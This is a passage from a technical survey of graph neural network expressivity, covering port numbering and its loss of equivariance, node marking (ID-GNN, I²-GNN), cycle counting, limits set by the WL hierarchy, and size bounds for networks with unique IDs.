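A ring with the clockwise numbering shows why the ratios cannot be very good, because all $n$ nodes must give the same answer. To dominate the ring, the network must select every node, although every third node is enough when $n$ is divisible by 3. The ratio is then 3, which equals $\Delta + 1$ because the maximum degree $\Delta$ is 2. To cover the edges, the network must again select all $n$ nodes, although $n/2$ are enough when $n$ is even, so the ratio is 2. For a matching, it must select all the edges or none. The full set of edges is not a matching, so it selects none, and no finite ratio is possible.

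The table gives the best ratios that Sato and colleagues derived for general $\Delta$. A 2-colouring gives each node one of two colours so that neighbours differ, which is possible only on some graphs. A weak 2-colouring requires only that each node has at least one neighbour of the other colour.

| Node features | Dominating set | Vertex cover | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | $\Delta+1$ | 2 | none |
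| Degree and weak 2-colouring | $(\Delta+1)/2$ | not given | $(\Delta+1)/2$ |
| Degree and 2-colouring | $(\Delta+1)/2$ | not given | any ratio above 1 |

With degrees alone, the ratio for dominating sets is no better than selecting every node would give. The ratio of 2 for vertex cover equals that of a simple greedy algorithm, though it is harder to achieve in a fixed number of rounds. GIN, GCN and the other networks without ports cannot improve on these ratios either.

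The colourings improve the results because they break the symmetry of the ring. But a graph can have many weak 2-colourings, and Sato and colleagues' algorithm for finding one starts from an arbitrary node. The improvement therefore depends on two arbitrary choices, the port numbers and the colouring.

### The same graph under different numberings

The clockwise numbering is a worst case, and other numberings can separate the hexagon from the triangles. Sato and colleagues number the ports by going through the list of edges and giving each edge the next free number at each end. This takes time proportional to the number of edges, but the numbering depends on the order of the list.

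On a triangle, the first edge to be numbered gets a 1 at both ends, the second gets a 1 and a 2, and the third gets a 2 at both ends, whatever order the edges are taken in. On a hexagon, the pattern depends on the order.

| Graph and order of edges | Edges with 1 and 1 | Edges with 1 and 2 | Edges with 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two triangles, any order | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hexagon: ab, bc, cd, de, ef, fa | 1 | 4 | 1 |
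| Hexagon: ab, cd, ef, bc, de, fa | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Hexagon: ab, de, bc, ef, cd, fa | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the first two orders for the hexagon, one layer and a sum are enough to distinguish it from the triangles. With the last order, no number of layers can distinguish them, because going around the hexagon once gives the same sequence of port numbers as going around a triangle twice.

The table also shows that a network that separates the hexagon from the triangles by counting these edges gives different outputs for the same hexagon when its edges are listed in a different order. A difference in output therefore does not prove that two graphs are non-isomorphic.

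Garg and colleagues used the same two graphs to show that success can depend on the numbering. They then proved that, for some consistent numberings, networks with ports cannot decide any of the following:

- the length of the shortest or the longest cycle
- the diameter, which is the greatest distance between two nodes
- the radius, which is the smallest distance within which some node can reach all others
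- the total number of cycles
- whether two cycles share an edge
- whether the graph contains $k$ nodes that are all adjacent to one another, for $k \geq 3$

The proofs use pairs of graphs whose nodes can be matched one-to-one so that matched nodes have the same features and the same surroundings, including port numbers. The hexagon and the two triangles are enough to prove several items on the list, since the triangles have shorter cycles, more cycles, and three mutually adjacent nodes.

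Decalin and bicyclopentyl illustrate the case of cycles that share an edge. Suppose we walk round the outer ring of ten atoms in decalin, and round each ring of five in bicyclopentyl. In both carbon skeletons, let port 1 at each junction lead to the other junction, port 2 to the next atom on the walk, and port 3 to the previous one. At every other atom, let port 1 lead to the previous atom and port 2 to the next. Between junctions, both walks pass through four atoms with the same port numbers. The walk in bicyclopentyl then returns to the junction where it started, while the walk in decalin reaches the other junction. The network cannot detect this difference, so it gives the two skeletons the same output.

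These results rule out a network that is right under every numbering, but some numberings may still separate a given pair of graphs. Garg and colleagues suggest trying several random numberings or learning one along with the network's weights. They also considered DimeNet, a network for molecules that uses distances and the angles between bonds. DimeNet separates the pairs they used to show the limits of port numbers, but they found another pair that it cannot separate even with port numbers added.

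### The loss of equivariance

The main objection to port numbers is that they make the network's output depend on an arbitrary choice. There are $d!$ ways to number a node's $d$ neighbours, which is 3,628,800 for ten neighbours. If the numbering follows the order in which the nodes or edges are stored, reordering them can change the prediction. Papp and Wattenhofer warn that such a network would need to be trained on an unreasonably large number of numberings, or might generalise poorly to new data.

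Bilgi and Atasu (2024), in *MEGA*, proved that equivariance is lost when the port numbers are arbitrary. They consider a layer that adds up the messages on all edges into a node,

$$h_v^{(t)} = \sum_{e \text{ into } v} \phi\big(h_{s(e)}^{(t-1)},\ x_e,\ \rho(e)\big),$$

where $s(e)$ is the sender, $x_e$ contains the features of the edge and $\rho(e)$ its port numbers. If the edges have different features, swapping the port numbers of two senders changes the inputs to $\phi$ and, in general, the sum. Suppose Ann pays 100 and Ben pays 20, and $\phi$ multiplies the amount by the incoming port number. The account's state is 140 if Ann has port 1 and 220 if Ben does, although the payments are the same.

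The proof shows that a network with ports can violate equivariance, but not every such network does. For example, the largest incoming port number equals the number of distinct senders under every numbering. *A Tight Expressivity Hierarchy* therefore treats ports as an "adversarial resource" and requires every construction to be correct for all valid numberings. Its method for finding shared attributes meets this standard. Ordinary training does not enforce the standard, so a trained network may still rely on which sender has which number.

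Bilgi and Atasu shuffled the port numbers at test time in two trained networks that use the additions of Egressy and colleagues. The F1 score fell for both networks on every dataset, six of simulated money laundering and one of Ethereum accounts. It fell by 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points for Multi-PNA, an MPNN, and by 5.5 to 15.5 points for Multi-FraudGT, a graph transformer. The networks therefore depended on the port numbers. But in the method of Egressy and colleagues, the numbers follow the times of the payments, so shuffling also destroys information about timing. The drop therefore doesn't measure only the harm from an arbitrary numbering.

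### When timestamps can fix the order

Egressy and colleagues answer the objection by taking the numbering from the data. They order each account's neighbours by the time of their earliest payment to or from that account. This requires sorting the $m$ edges once before training, which takes $O(m \log m)$ time. They argue that the order is meaningful in this application because two otherwise identical patterns of payments can mean different things if the payments happened in a different order.

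This reply holds if no two neighbours of an account tie for the same place. Relabelling the accounts then leaves the port numbers unchanged, because each payment keeps its timestamp, so the network is equivariant. Bilgi and Atasu's proof does not apply here, because it swaps the port numbers without changing the timestamps. Later payments also cannot change the order of existing neighbours, although the port numbers can depend on when the records begin.

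If two neighbours first paid an account at the same recorded time, something else has to break the tie, and the numbering is arbitrary again. This can easily happen when a bank processes payments in batches or records only the date. Graphs without timestamps, such as molecules, can't be numbered this way.

A network can also count senders without numbering them. Bilgi and Atasu's MEGA-GNN first aggregates the parallel edges from each sender, then aggregates the results across senders. If Ann makes payments of 60 and 50 and Ben makes one of 100, the first step gives totals of 110 and 100, and the second can find the larger total or count the senders. Neither step depends on an order, so the network remains equivariant. It outscored networks with port numbers in most of Bilgi and Atasu's comparisons.

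Grouping edges by sender does only part of what port numbers do. On a simple graph, each group contains a single edge, so the two steps amount to ordinary aggregation and colour refinement limits the network again. To separate a hexagon from two triangles, a network needs a way to distinguish one neighbour from another, and port numbers can provide one only if the numbering is favourable.

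## What does marking one node at a time add?

An MPNN cannot separate a hexagon from two triangles because nothing in a message shows that it has returned to the node where it began. Ego IDs add this information by running the network once for each node it has to classify, with only that node marked, and keeping only that node's result. This requires no arbitrary numbering of the nodes, and it separates many graphs that colour refinement cannot. However, a network with one mark cannot separate any pair of graphs that 2-WL fails to separate, though adding a second mark separates some of those pairs.

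### One run for each node

You, Gomes-Selman and colleagues (2021), in *Identity-aware Graph Neural Networks*, introduced the method under the name ID-GNN. Write $h_{u|v}^{(t)}$ for the state of node $u$ after $t$ layers in the run that marks $v$. Each run starts from

$$h_{u|v}^{(0)} = \big(x_u,\ [u = v]\big),$$

where the bracket is 1 if $u = v$ and 0 otherwise. Ordinary message-passing layers follow, and the output for $v$ is its own final state, $h_{v|v}^{(L)}$. You and colleagues give the marked node a separate message function instead of a feature, but a single function that receives the feature can do the same. They also restrict the run for $v$ to the nodes within $L$ steps of it, since no others can affect its state in $L$ layers. The method still takes one run per node instead of one per graph, and sources disagree about how much time this adds in practice.

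The earlier theorem still applies within each run, so the network can distinguish no more than colour refinement does on the marked graph. The gain comes from adding the mark to the graph. The method remains equivariant because it marks every node in turn, so relabelling the nodes only changes the order of the runs.

Nodes in the same orbit still get the same output, as with any equivariant method, so unlike port numbers, ego IDs cannot select a single leaf of a star.

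Programs that test whether graphs are isomorphic, such as nauty and Traces, have long used marks in a similar way. Dupty and Lee (2022) describe the procedure in *Graph Representation Learning with Individualization and Refinement*. The program first runs colour refinement. If some nodes still share a colour, it chooses one such colour, gives one node of that colour a new, unique colour (individualisation), and refines again. To keep the result independent of node order, it has to try every node of the chosen colour, each in a separate branch. It repeats this within each branch until all nodes have different colours. The tree of branches can grow exponentially, so the programs use automorphisms to prune it.

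ID-GNN carries out only one level of this search. It marks every node in turn, whatever its colour, and never adds a second mark.

### How the mark returns

Suppose the marked node starts with state 1 and all others with 0, and each layer replaces a node's state with the sum of its neighbours' states. The table shows the states after each layer for a triangle with nodes a, b and c, where a is marked, and a hexagon with nodes 1 to 6, where node 1 is marked.

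| Layers | Triangle: a, b, c | Hexagon: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 3 | 0, 3, 0, 2, 0, 3 |

After two layers, the marked node has state 2 in both graphs, because the mark has gone to each of its two neighbours and come back. After three layers, it has state 2 in the triangle, one for each direction around it, and 0 in the hexagon, where no three-step walk returns to the start. Every node of the two triangles therefore gets the output 2, and every node of the hexagon gets 0. Soeteman and ten Cate (2025), in *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization*, write the same test as a logical formula. In it, the current node is named $x$, and the formula is true if three steps along edges from $x$ can end at $x$.

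On a directed ring of $\ell$ nodes, the mark first returns to the marked node after $\ell$ layers. *A Tight Expressivity Hierarchy for GNN-Based Entity Resolution in Master Data Management* proves that a network with ego IDs needs at least $\ell$ layers to separate two such rings from a single ring of $2\ell$ nodes.

Marks also help with predictions about pairs of nodes. You et al. score a pair by marking one node and reading the state of the other. In the table, each hexagon node first has a nonzero state at the layer equal to its distance from node 1: layer one for nodes 2 and 6, two for nodes 3 and 5, and three for node 4. A link predictor can therefore treat neighbours and opposite nodes differently, although all six nodes lie in one orbit. You et al. trained four architectures to classify pairs by distance on four datasets. Accuracy was between 96% and 100% with marks, compared with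 30% to 72% without them.

### Closed walks are not cycles

A walk is a sequence of steps along edges and may repeat nodes. It is closed if it ends where it began. A path is a walk that repeats no node. A cycle is a closed walk that repeats no node apart from its start and, in an undirected graph, uses no edge twice.

In the table above, a node's state after $t$ layers is the number of walks of length $t$ from that node to the marked one. If $A$ is the adjacency matrix, the state of the marked node $v$ is $(A^t)_{vv}$, the number of closed walks of length $t$ from $v$.

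Jiaxuan You and colleagues claimed that an ID-GNN with $K$ layers can count the cycles of every length up to $K$ through each node. Their proof by induction assumes that the network has counted the paths of length $k$ from every node to the marked node $v$, then adds up the counts at the neighbours of a node $u$ to get the number of paths of length $k+1$ from $u$ to $v$. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Boosting the Cycle Counting Power of Graph Neural Networks with I²-GNNs* that this step fails for paths, because a path from a neighbour of $u$ to $v$ may already pass through $u$. Adding $u$ at the front then produces a walk that visits $u$ twice. The induction is valid for walks, so it proves only that ID-GNNs can count closed walks.

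In the hexagon, a fourth layer would give node 1 the state $3 + 3 = 6$, but the graph has no cycle of length four. All six closed walks go out and come back along the same edges.

Jiaxuan You and colleagues also propose a faster version that uses no marks and gives each node the numbers $(A^k)_{vv}$ as extra features. They call these numbers cycle counts, but these too are counts of closed walks. Among 100 random graphs with 64 nodes of degree 4, which colour refinement cannot tell apart, counts up to length three distinguished 11% and counts up to length six distinguished all.

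The original claim does hold for lengths two and three. Egressy and colleagues observe that closed walks this short cannot repeat an intermediate node, provided no edge joins a node to itself. A closed walk of length three goes from $v$ to $u$, then to $w$, then back to $v$. Every step moves to a different node, so $u$, $v$ and $w$ are distinct and the walk is a cycle. In a directed graph, a closed walk of length two is also a cycle, such as a payment followed by a payment back. In an undirected graph, it crosses one edge in both directions, so counting such walks from $v$ gives the degree $d_v$.

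One of You and colleagues' main applications needs only these lengths. The clustering coefficient of a node is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are adjacent to each other, which equals

$$\frac{(A^3)_{vv}}{d_v(d_v-1)}.$$

The numerator counts each triangle through $v$ twice, once in each direction, and the denominator counts each pair of neighbours twice. The error in the proof does not affect this formula.

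At length four, some closed walks are not cycles, but a network can subtract them. The number of 4-cycles through $v$ in an undirected graph is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big((A^4)_{vv} - d_v^2 - \sum_{u \in N(v)} (d_u - 1)\Big).$$

The term $d_v^2$ counts the walks that return to $v$ after two steps and then leave again. The sum counts the walks that go from $v$ through $u$ to a third node and back the same way. For the hexagon, the formula gives $(6 - 4 - 2)/2 = 0$. Huang and colleagues proved by a related construction that networks with one mark can count the cycles of length three and four through each node. They also proved that these networks cannot count longer cycles through each node.

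### A marked node adjacent to all others

The counterexample for longer cycles starts with two six-node graphs, a pair of separate triangles and a hexagon. It adds one node to each, here called the hub, and connects it to all six original nodes.

In the hexagon graph, the hub lies on six cycles of length five, each made up of the hub and four consecutive nodes of the hexagon. In the triangle graph, it lies on none, because a path of four nodes does not fit in a triangle. Egressy and colleagues introduce the example as being about cycles of length six and then argue with cycles of length five, but the example works for both lengths.

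Suppose we mark the hub. In both graphs, the hub has six unmarked neighbours, each adjacent to the hub and two other unmarked nodes. If the six unmarked nodes share a state after one layer, they also share a state after the next, and that state is the same in both graphs. The same sums as before give the following states.

| Layers | Hub | Each of the other six nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
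| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 |
| 4 | 60 | 32 |
| 5 | 192 | 124 |

Both hubs have 192 closed walks of length five. In the hexagon graph, 12 of these go round a 5-cycle, and in the triangle graph none do. No choice of aggregation or update function can recover this difference. Huang and colleagues extend the example to all longer cycles by using two rings of length $L$ in one graph and one ring of length $2L$ in the other. The hub of the single ring lies on cycles of length $L+2$, and the hub of the two smaller rings does not.

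Marking the hub adds nothing because colour refinement can already single it out by its degree, which is 6 while every other node has degree 3. Marking one of the other nodes helps because each lies on three triangles in the triangle graph, two through the hub and one without it, but on only two in the hexagon graph. A readout over all seven nodes therefore separates the graphs, even though the hub's own output is the same in both.

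Soeteman and ten Cate's networks pass this information on to the hub. They run an MPNN with each node marked in turn, add the result to that node's features, and then run an ordinary MPNN on the unmarked graph. ID-GNN is the special case in which the final MPNN does nothing. If the final MPNN has at least one layer, the two hubs receive different triangle counts from their neighbours and so get different states.

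The second stage also helps with the Frucht graph. Three layers with a mark separate the nine nodes that lie in triangles from the other three. As shown earlier, colour refinement that starts from this distinction gives all twelve nodes different colours, so an ordinary MPNN that starts from it can also tell them all apart.

### The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph

No network that marks one node at a time can distinguish certain pairs of graphs, even if it has a second stage. The smallest standard example is the 4×4 rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, which have 16 nodes each. The nodes of both can be drawn as the squares of a 4×4 board. In the rook's graph, two squares are adjacent if they share a row or a column. In the Shrikhande graph, the board wraps round at its edges, and each square is adjacent to the next square up, down, left and right, and to the next square each way along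 one of the two diagonals.

Both graphs are vertex-transitive. Permuting the rows and columns can move any square of the rook's graph to any other, and shifting the whole board can do the same in the Shrikhande graph. Both are also strongly regular, like the Paley graph. Their parameters are (16, 6, 2, 2), meaning that each of the 16 nodes has 6 neighbours and any two nodes share 2 neighbours, whether or not they are adjacent.

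These four numbers determine what happens after one node is marked. Each neighbour of the marked node has 6 neighbours: the marked node, 2 nodes adjacent to both, and 3 others. Each node not adjacent to the marked node shares 2 neighbours with it and has 4 others.

| Node | How many | Adjacent to the marked node | Adjacent to its neighbours | Adjacent to other nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked node | 1 | – | 6 | 0 |
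| Neighbour of the marked node | 6 | yes | 2 | 3 |
| Any other node | 9 | no | 2 | 4 |

Colour refinement reaches these three groups after one round and then stops, because any two nodes in the same group have the same number of neighbours in each of the three groups. These counts are the same for both graphs and for every choice of marked node, so all 32 runs, 16 on each graph, end with the same collection of states. A second stage does not help, because every node starts it with the same features and both graphs are regular of degree 6.

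Yet the graphs differ in how the marked node's neighbours are connected. In the rook's graph, the neighbours are the three other squares in the marked node's row and the three in its column. The three in the row are all adjacent to each other, and so are the three in the column, but no edge joins the two groups, so the six neighbours form two triangles. In the Shrikhande graph, the six neighbours form a hexagon. In each graph, the marked node and its neighbours therefore form one of the two graphs from the previous example.

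Each row and each column of the rook's graph is a set of four mutually adjacent nodes, so the graph has eight such sets. The Shrikhande graph has none, because the neighbors of each node form a hexagon, which contains no triangle. A network with one mark cannot tell the two graphs apart, so it cannot decide whether a graph contains four mutually adjacent nodes. Huang and colleagues note that it also cannot count the cycles of length eight in a whole graph, since the two graphs have different numbers of them.

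### The ceiling for one mark

Frasca, Bronstein and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Extending Subgraph GNNs by Rethinking Their Symmetries*, proved that networks with one mark distinguish no more graphs than 2-WL does (they call this test 3-WL). The result covers a wider family of networks, which run an MPNN on one altered copy of the graph for each node. Each copy marks the node, deletes it, or keeps only its neighbourhood, and the networks may exchange information between runs. Huang and colleagues showed that marking is the strongest of these choices, because a network can use the mark to ignore that node's messages or to identify the nodes near it.

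Frasca and colleagues' proof uses a class of networks that operate on three-dimensional arrays of numbers, but a more direct argument works for plain marking. It shows that if 2-WL and the network start from the same node features, the colour that 2-WL gives to the pair $(v,u)$ after $t$ rounds determines $h_{u|v}^{(t)}$, the state of $u$ when $v$ is marked.

Before the first round, the colour of $(v,u)$ records whether $u = v$, and so whether $u$ is marked in the run that marks $v$. In each later round, the colour of $(v,u)$ contains the previous colours of $(v,w)$ and $(w,u)$ for every node $w$. The colour of $(w,u)$ determines whether $w$ is $u$, a neighbour of $u$ or neither. By the induction hypothesis, the colour of $(v,w)$ determines the state of $w$ in the run that marks $v$. Together, these colours determine the old state of $u$ and the multiset of its neighbours' old states, and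 hence the new state of $u$.

Marking one node at a time cannot distinguish any two strongly regular graphs with the same parameters, because 2-WL cannot distinguish them. Grohe notes this limit of 2-WL for the rook's and Shrikhande graphs.

### A second mark

Suppose we mark any node $v$ of the rook's graph or the Shrikhande graph, then give a different mark to one of its neighbours, $u$. In both graphs, $u$ and $v$ have two common neighbours. After one layer, these common neighbours can differ from all other nodes, because only they have received messages from both marked nodes. In the rook's graph, the common neighbours are adjacent. If $u$ and $v$ share a row, for example, they are the other two squares in that row. In the Shrikhande graph, they are the nodes on either side of $u$ in the hexagon around $v$, and they are not adjacent. A second layer detects whether the common neighbours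 are adjacent, so two marks and two layers separate the graphs.

Huang and colleagues built this idea into a network called I²-GNN. It runs an MPNN once for every node $v$ and every neighbour $u$ of $v$, with both marked, then merges the results over all $u$ to get a state for $v$. Because it uses every neighbour, it makes no arbitrary choice. Their appendix mistakenly swaps the two graphs, attributing the two triangles to the Shrikhande graph and the hexagon to the rook's graph, but the argument still works once this is corrected.

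The second mark lets the network count longer cycles. With one mark at $u$, it can count three-step paths from $u$, and the mark at $v$ lets it exclude those that pass through $v$. Adding the step from $v$ to $u$ gives a four-step path from $v$. If that path ends at another neighbour of $v$, one more step completes a cycle of length five. The network sums these cases over all neighbours $u$ of $v$ and halves the total, because it counts each cycle in both directions.

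To count cycles of length six, the network finds the nodes that can be reached from $v$ by both a two-step path and a four-step path. For each node, it multiplies the number of two-step paths by the number of four-step paths, then adds up the products. It then subtracts the counts of three patterns in which the two paths share an intermediate node and so do not form a cycle. I²-GNN can therefore count all cycles of length three to six through each node. 2-WL can count cycles up to length seven but cannot distinguish the rook's and Shrikhande graphs. I²-GNN is at most as powerful as 3-WL.

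Huang and colleagues also trained the networks to count cycles, on 5,000 artificial graphs and on 16,200 molecules from the ChEMBL database. The table gives the average error at each node, divided by the standard deviation of the correct counts.

| Network | Artificial, length 4 | Artificial, length 5 | Artificial, length 6 | Molecules, length 4 | Molecules, length 5 | Molecules, length 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
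| No mark | 0.2742 | 0.2088 | 0.1555 | 0.0780 | 0.4307 | 0.4268 |
| One mark (ID-GNN) | 0.0022 | 0.0490 | 0.0495 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0024 |
| Two marks (I²-GNN) | 0.0016 | 0.0028 | 0.0082 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

On the artificial graphs, the error with one mark is more than twenty times as large at length five as at length four, as the theory suggests. On molecules, the error does not rise at length five. A likely reason is that few molecules contain rings of three atoms. A closed walk of length five that is not a cycle must go round a triangle and make a detour along one edge. In a graph without triangles, every closed walk of length five is therefore a cycle, and one mark is enough to count them.

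One mark also separates decalin from bicyclopentyl. In bicyclopentyl, every carbon lies on a ring of five, so a message from the marked carbon can return to it after five layers. In decalin, every ring has even length, so the message cannot return after an odd number of layers. On a benchmark of pairs of strongly regular graphs, ID-GNN separated 0%, consistent with the theoretical limit, while I²-GNN separated 100%.

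### Marking repeatedly or selectively

Soeteman and ten Cate extend the method to any number of marks. Their network of depth 0 is an ordinary MPNN. A network of depth $d$ marks each node in turn, runs a network of depth $d-1$ on the marked graph, adds the result to that node's features, and finally runs an ordinary MPNN. At depth 2, the inner network therefore receives a graph with one marked node and marks a second, which can be any node in the graph, not only a neighbour of the first.

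They proved that depth $d$ distinguishes no more than $(d+1)$-WL does. For $d = 1$, this is the upper bound that Frasca and colleagues found. They also proved that depth $d$ separates some nodes that $d$-WL cannot, so each additional mark adds at most one level of the WL hierarchy, and on some graphs it adds a full level. They conjecture, but do not prove, that $(d+1)$-WL is always strictly stronger than depth $d$.

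If $d$ rounds of individualisation and refinement, the procedure used in isomorphism programs, separate two graphs, then a network of depth $d$ also separates them. At depth 1, the network separates some graphs that one round of the procedure does not, because the final MPNN can combine the results of different runs according to how the marked nodes are connected. It is not known whether this advantage persists at greater depths.

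The main drawback of repeated marking is running time, since depth $d$ requires on the order of $n^d$ runs on a graph with $n$ nodes. Memory grows much more slowly, because the network can process the runs one at a time and store only about $(d+1)n$ states. A network that follows $(d+1)$-WL directly stores a state for each of the $n^{d+1}$ tuples of nodes.

To reduce the number of runs, Soeteman and ten Cate restrict each marked graph to the nodes within a fixed radius of the mark. They tested this on ZINC, a set of molecules whose target value depends partly on the number of rings. Without marks, GIN's average error was 0.193. With one mark, it was 0.191 at radius 1, 0.189 at radius 2 and 0.149 at radius 3. The drop at radius 3 makes sense, since that is the smallest radius at which an atom's neighbourhood contains a whole six-atom ring. A second mark at radius 3 reduced the error only a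 little further, to 0.140.

The second mark mattered much more on strongly regular graphs. In four experiments, networks had to recognise ten such graphs under random relabellings. Networks with one mark did no better than guessing, while those with two marks succeeded, even on relabellings unseen in training. A competing method, which gives every node a different colour and breaks ties arbitrarily, can in principle distinguish all the graphs. It failed on new relabellings because its colours depend on the order of the nodes.

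Marking only some of the nodes takes less computation, but it can reintroduce this problem. Dupty and Lee's network learns which nodes to mark. An initial MPNN computes the node states, then a recurrent network that keeps a record of earlier choices scores each node. The network makes $k$ copies of the graph and marks a different one of the $k$ highest-scoring nodes in each copy. After another round of message passing, it merges the copies into one and repeats the process. Because of the merging, the number of copies stays at $k$ per round.

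The difficulty arises when more than $k$ nodes tie for the highest score. On the Frucht graph, the initial MPNN gives all twelve nodes the same state and therefore the same score. With $k = 1$, the order in which the nodes are listed may then decide whether the marked node is in a triangle, and the output can depend on that order. Isomorphism programs avoid this by trying every node of the chosen colour, skipping a node only when an automorphism guarantees that its branch would repeat another.

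## What can the three additions do together, and which of them does a task need?

Each of the three additions fails on some graphs by itself. Reverse message passing cannot distinguish two directed triangles from a directed hexagon. Port numbers add nothing if the numbering looks the same from every node. Marking a node adds nothing if that node is a hub adjacent to all the others. Egressy and colleagues proved that the three together let a network give every node of a connected directed multigraph its own ID, and a large enough network with unique IDs can detect any pattern. But many tasks need only one or two of the additions, and leaving out port numbers when a task doesn't need them avoids an arbitrary choice of numbering.

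### Numbering the nodes outwards from the mark

The network imitates a breadth-first algorithm, which starts at the marked node, goes on to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, and so on. The graph only has to be connected when one ignores the direction of the edges. If it has $n$ nodes, the algorithm works as follows:

- The marked node starts with the ID 1, and the others start without an ID.
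- In each round, every node that has just received its ID proposes an ID to each neighbour. The proposal is the sender's own ID followed by one more digit. For a neighbour that the sender has an edge to, this digit is the sender's outgoing port number for it. For a neighbour with an edge to the sender, the digit is $n$ plus the sender's incoming port number.
- A node without an ID takes the smallest proposal it receives. A node that has an ID ignores all proposals.

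Port numbers are at most $n-1$, so the largest possible digit is $2n-1$ and the IDs are numbers in base $2n$. With five nodes, they are ordinary decimal numbers.

Suppose account A pays B, B pays D, C pays both A and D, and E pays B. The run marks A. A has outgoing port 1 to B and incoming port 1 from C. B has outgoing port 1 to D and incoming ports 1 from E and 2 from A. C has outgoing ports 1 to A and 2 to D.

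| Round | Sender | Proposals | What the receivers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, with ID 1 | 11 to B, 16 to C | B takes 11 and C takes 16 |
| 2 | B, with ID 11 | 111 to D, 116 to E, 117 to A | D takes 111 and E takes 116 |
| 2 | C, with ID 16 | 161 to A, 162 to D | D prefers 111, and A already has an ID |

After two rounds, the five accounts have the IDs 1, 11, 16, 111 and 116. The algorithm needs all three additions. Without the mark, no node would have an ID to start from. Without port numbers, D and E could both get the same proposal from B. Without reverse message passing, C would never get an ID, because no edge leads to it.

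A network can carry out one round per layer. Two coordinates of each node's state record whether the node has just received its ID and whether it received it earlier. A perceptron turns each incoming message into a proposal, or into a very large number if the sender has no proposal, and the aggregation takes the minimum. GIN sums the messages instead, but a sum of suitably encoded messages determines the whole multiset, including its smallest element.

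### Why no two nodes get the same ID

Nodes at different distances from the mark have IDs of different lengths. A node $k$ steps away receives its first proposals in round $k$, and each round adds one digit, so its ID has $k+1$ digits. The first digit is always 1, so leading zeros can't make a longer ID equal to a shorter one.

For nodes at the same distance, the proof is by induction. Suppose that all nodes at distance $k-1$ have different IDs, and take two nodes at distance $k$. If they accepted proposals from different senders, their IDs differ in the first $k$ digits, which are the senders' IDs. If they accepted proposals from the same sender, their IDs differ in the last digit, because the sender's outgoing port numbers are all different, its incoming ones are too, and adding $n$ to the incoming ones ensures that none equals an outgoing one. In the example, D has outgoing port 1 at B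 and E has incoming port 1, so without the added 5 both would have the ID 111.

The last digit is the sender's port number for the receiver, so the receiver has to learn that number. In Egressy and colleagues' example of a star, a marked centre that numbers its three leaves 1, 2 and 3 gives them the IDs 11, 12 and 13. If each leaf saw only its own port number, all three would get 11. Marking a leaf instead of the centre would not help, because the other two leaves would still receive identical messages from the centre.

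On undirected graphs, the mark and the port numbers are enough, because messages already travel both ways along every edge.

### From unique IDs to any pattern

With unique IDs, each node can build a map of the graph. It starts with a list of its own edges, written as pairs of IDs, and at each layer adds its neighbours' lists to its own. In the example, A eventually has the list 1→11, 11→111, 16→1, 16→111 and 116→11, which shows that money can go from C to D both directly and through A and B. Without IDs, the lists would be of little use. A node in a hexagon would receive more and more entries for nodes with two neighbours, but could not distinguish new nodes from repeats.

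Loukas (2019), in *What graph neural networks cannot learn*, turned this idea into a general theorem. A network can compute every function of a connected graph that a computer program can compute, if it meets four conditions:

- Every node has a unique ID.
- The message and update functions can themselves compute anything a program can.
- The network has at least as many layers as the diameter of the graph.
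- The states can have as many coordinates as necessary.

The proof shows that such networks are equivalent to LOCAL, a model of distributed computing. In LOCAL, computers with unique names exchange messages of unlimited length, so each can learn the whole network and then solve the problem alone.

Egressy and colleagues combine the two results. The first layers assign the IDs, and later layers collect the edges into a list. To decide whether the marked node belongs to a copy of some pattern, the network searches this list for matching nodes and edges. If the pattern is connected and has $h$ nodes, all of them lie within $h-1$ steps of the marked node, so the network can ignore the rest of the graph.

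A network with all three additions can detect that the rook's graph contains four mutually adjacent nodes and the Shrikhande graph does not, but a network with a single mark and no port numbers cannot. No fixed $k$-WL test limits the network with all three, because for every $k$, $k$-WL fails to separate some non-isomorphic graphs.

The theorem has little bearing on networks of ordinary size. Egressy and colleagues state their corollary for GIN, but a GIN layer with a small perceptron cannot search a long list of edges for a pattern. Loukas's second and third conditions, on the functions and the number of layers, can require a very large network, as can the fourth.

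### How large does the network have to be?

Loukas also proved that unique IDs don't remove the need for large networks. Suppose a network has $d$ layers and width $w$, the largest number of coordinates in a state. Each coordinate has $p$ bits, where $p$ grows in proportion to $\log n$ so that a coordinate can hold one ID. Each message then carries about $wp$ bits, so an edge can carry only about $dwp$ bits in each direction over all layers. The network fails if a node needs more information than this from the far side of the edge.

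Computer scientists had already proved many such limits for CONGEST, a version of LOCAL that allows at most $b$ bits per message. Loukas showed that if a problem takes at least $d$ rounds in CONGEST, no network with fewer than $d$ layers can solve it unless its width exceeds $(b - \log_2 n)/p$. The table gives some of the resulting bounds, up to constant factors. Each holds for some graphs with $n$ nodes, even if all nodes have IDs.

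| Problem | Minimum size of the network |
|---|---|
| Is there a cycle of a given even length, 4 or more? | $dw \geq \sqrt{n}/\log n$ |
| Is there a cycle of a given odd length, 5 or more? | $dw \geq n/\log n$ |
| What is the diameter? | $dw \geq n/\log n$ |
| What is the shortest path between two nodes, even approximately? | $d\sqrt{w} \geq \sqrt{n}/\log n$ |
| What is the minimum vertex cover? | $d \geq n^2/\log^2 n$ if $w$ is constant |

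The bounds for cycles are surprisingly high. Five layers are enough for a message to go round a cycle of length five, but the width of a five-layer network must still grow almost in proportion to $n$, since a node may have to pass on information about many neighbours. For vertex cover, IDs let a network find the minimum, though at constant width it needs almost $n^2$ layers on some graphs. With only degrees and port numbers, no network of any size can guarantee a cover smaller than twice the minimum.

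These are worst-case results, and they cover only networks without a readout over the whole graph. With IDs and a powerful enough readout, one layer is enough. Each node collects the IDs of its neighbours, and the readout reconstructs the graph from these lists and computes the answer from it.

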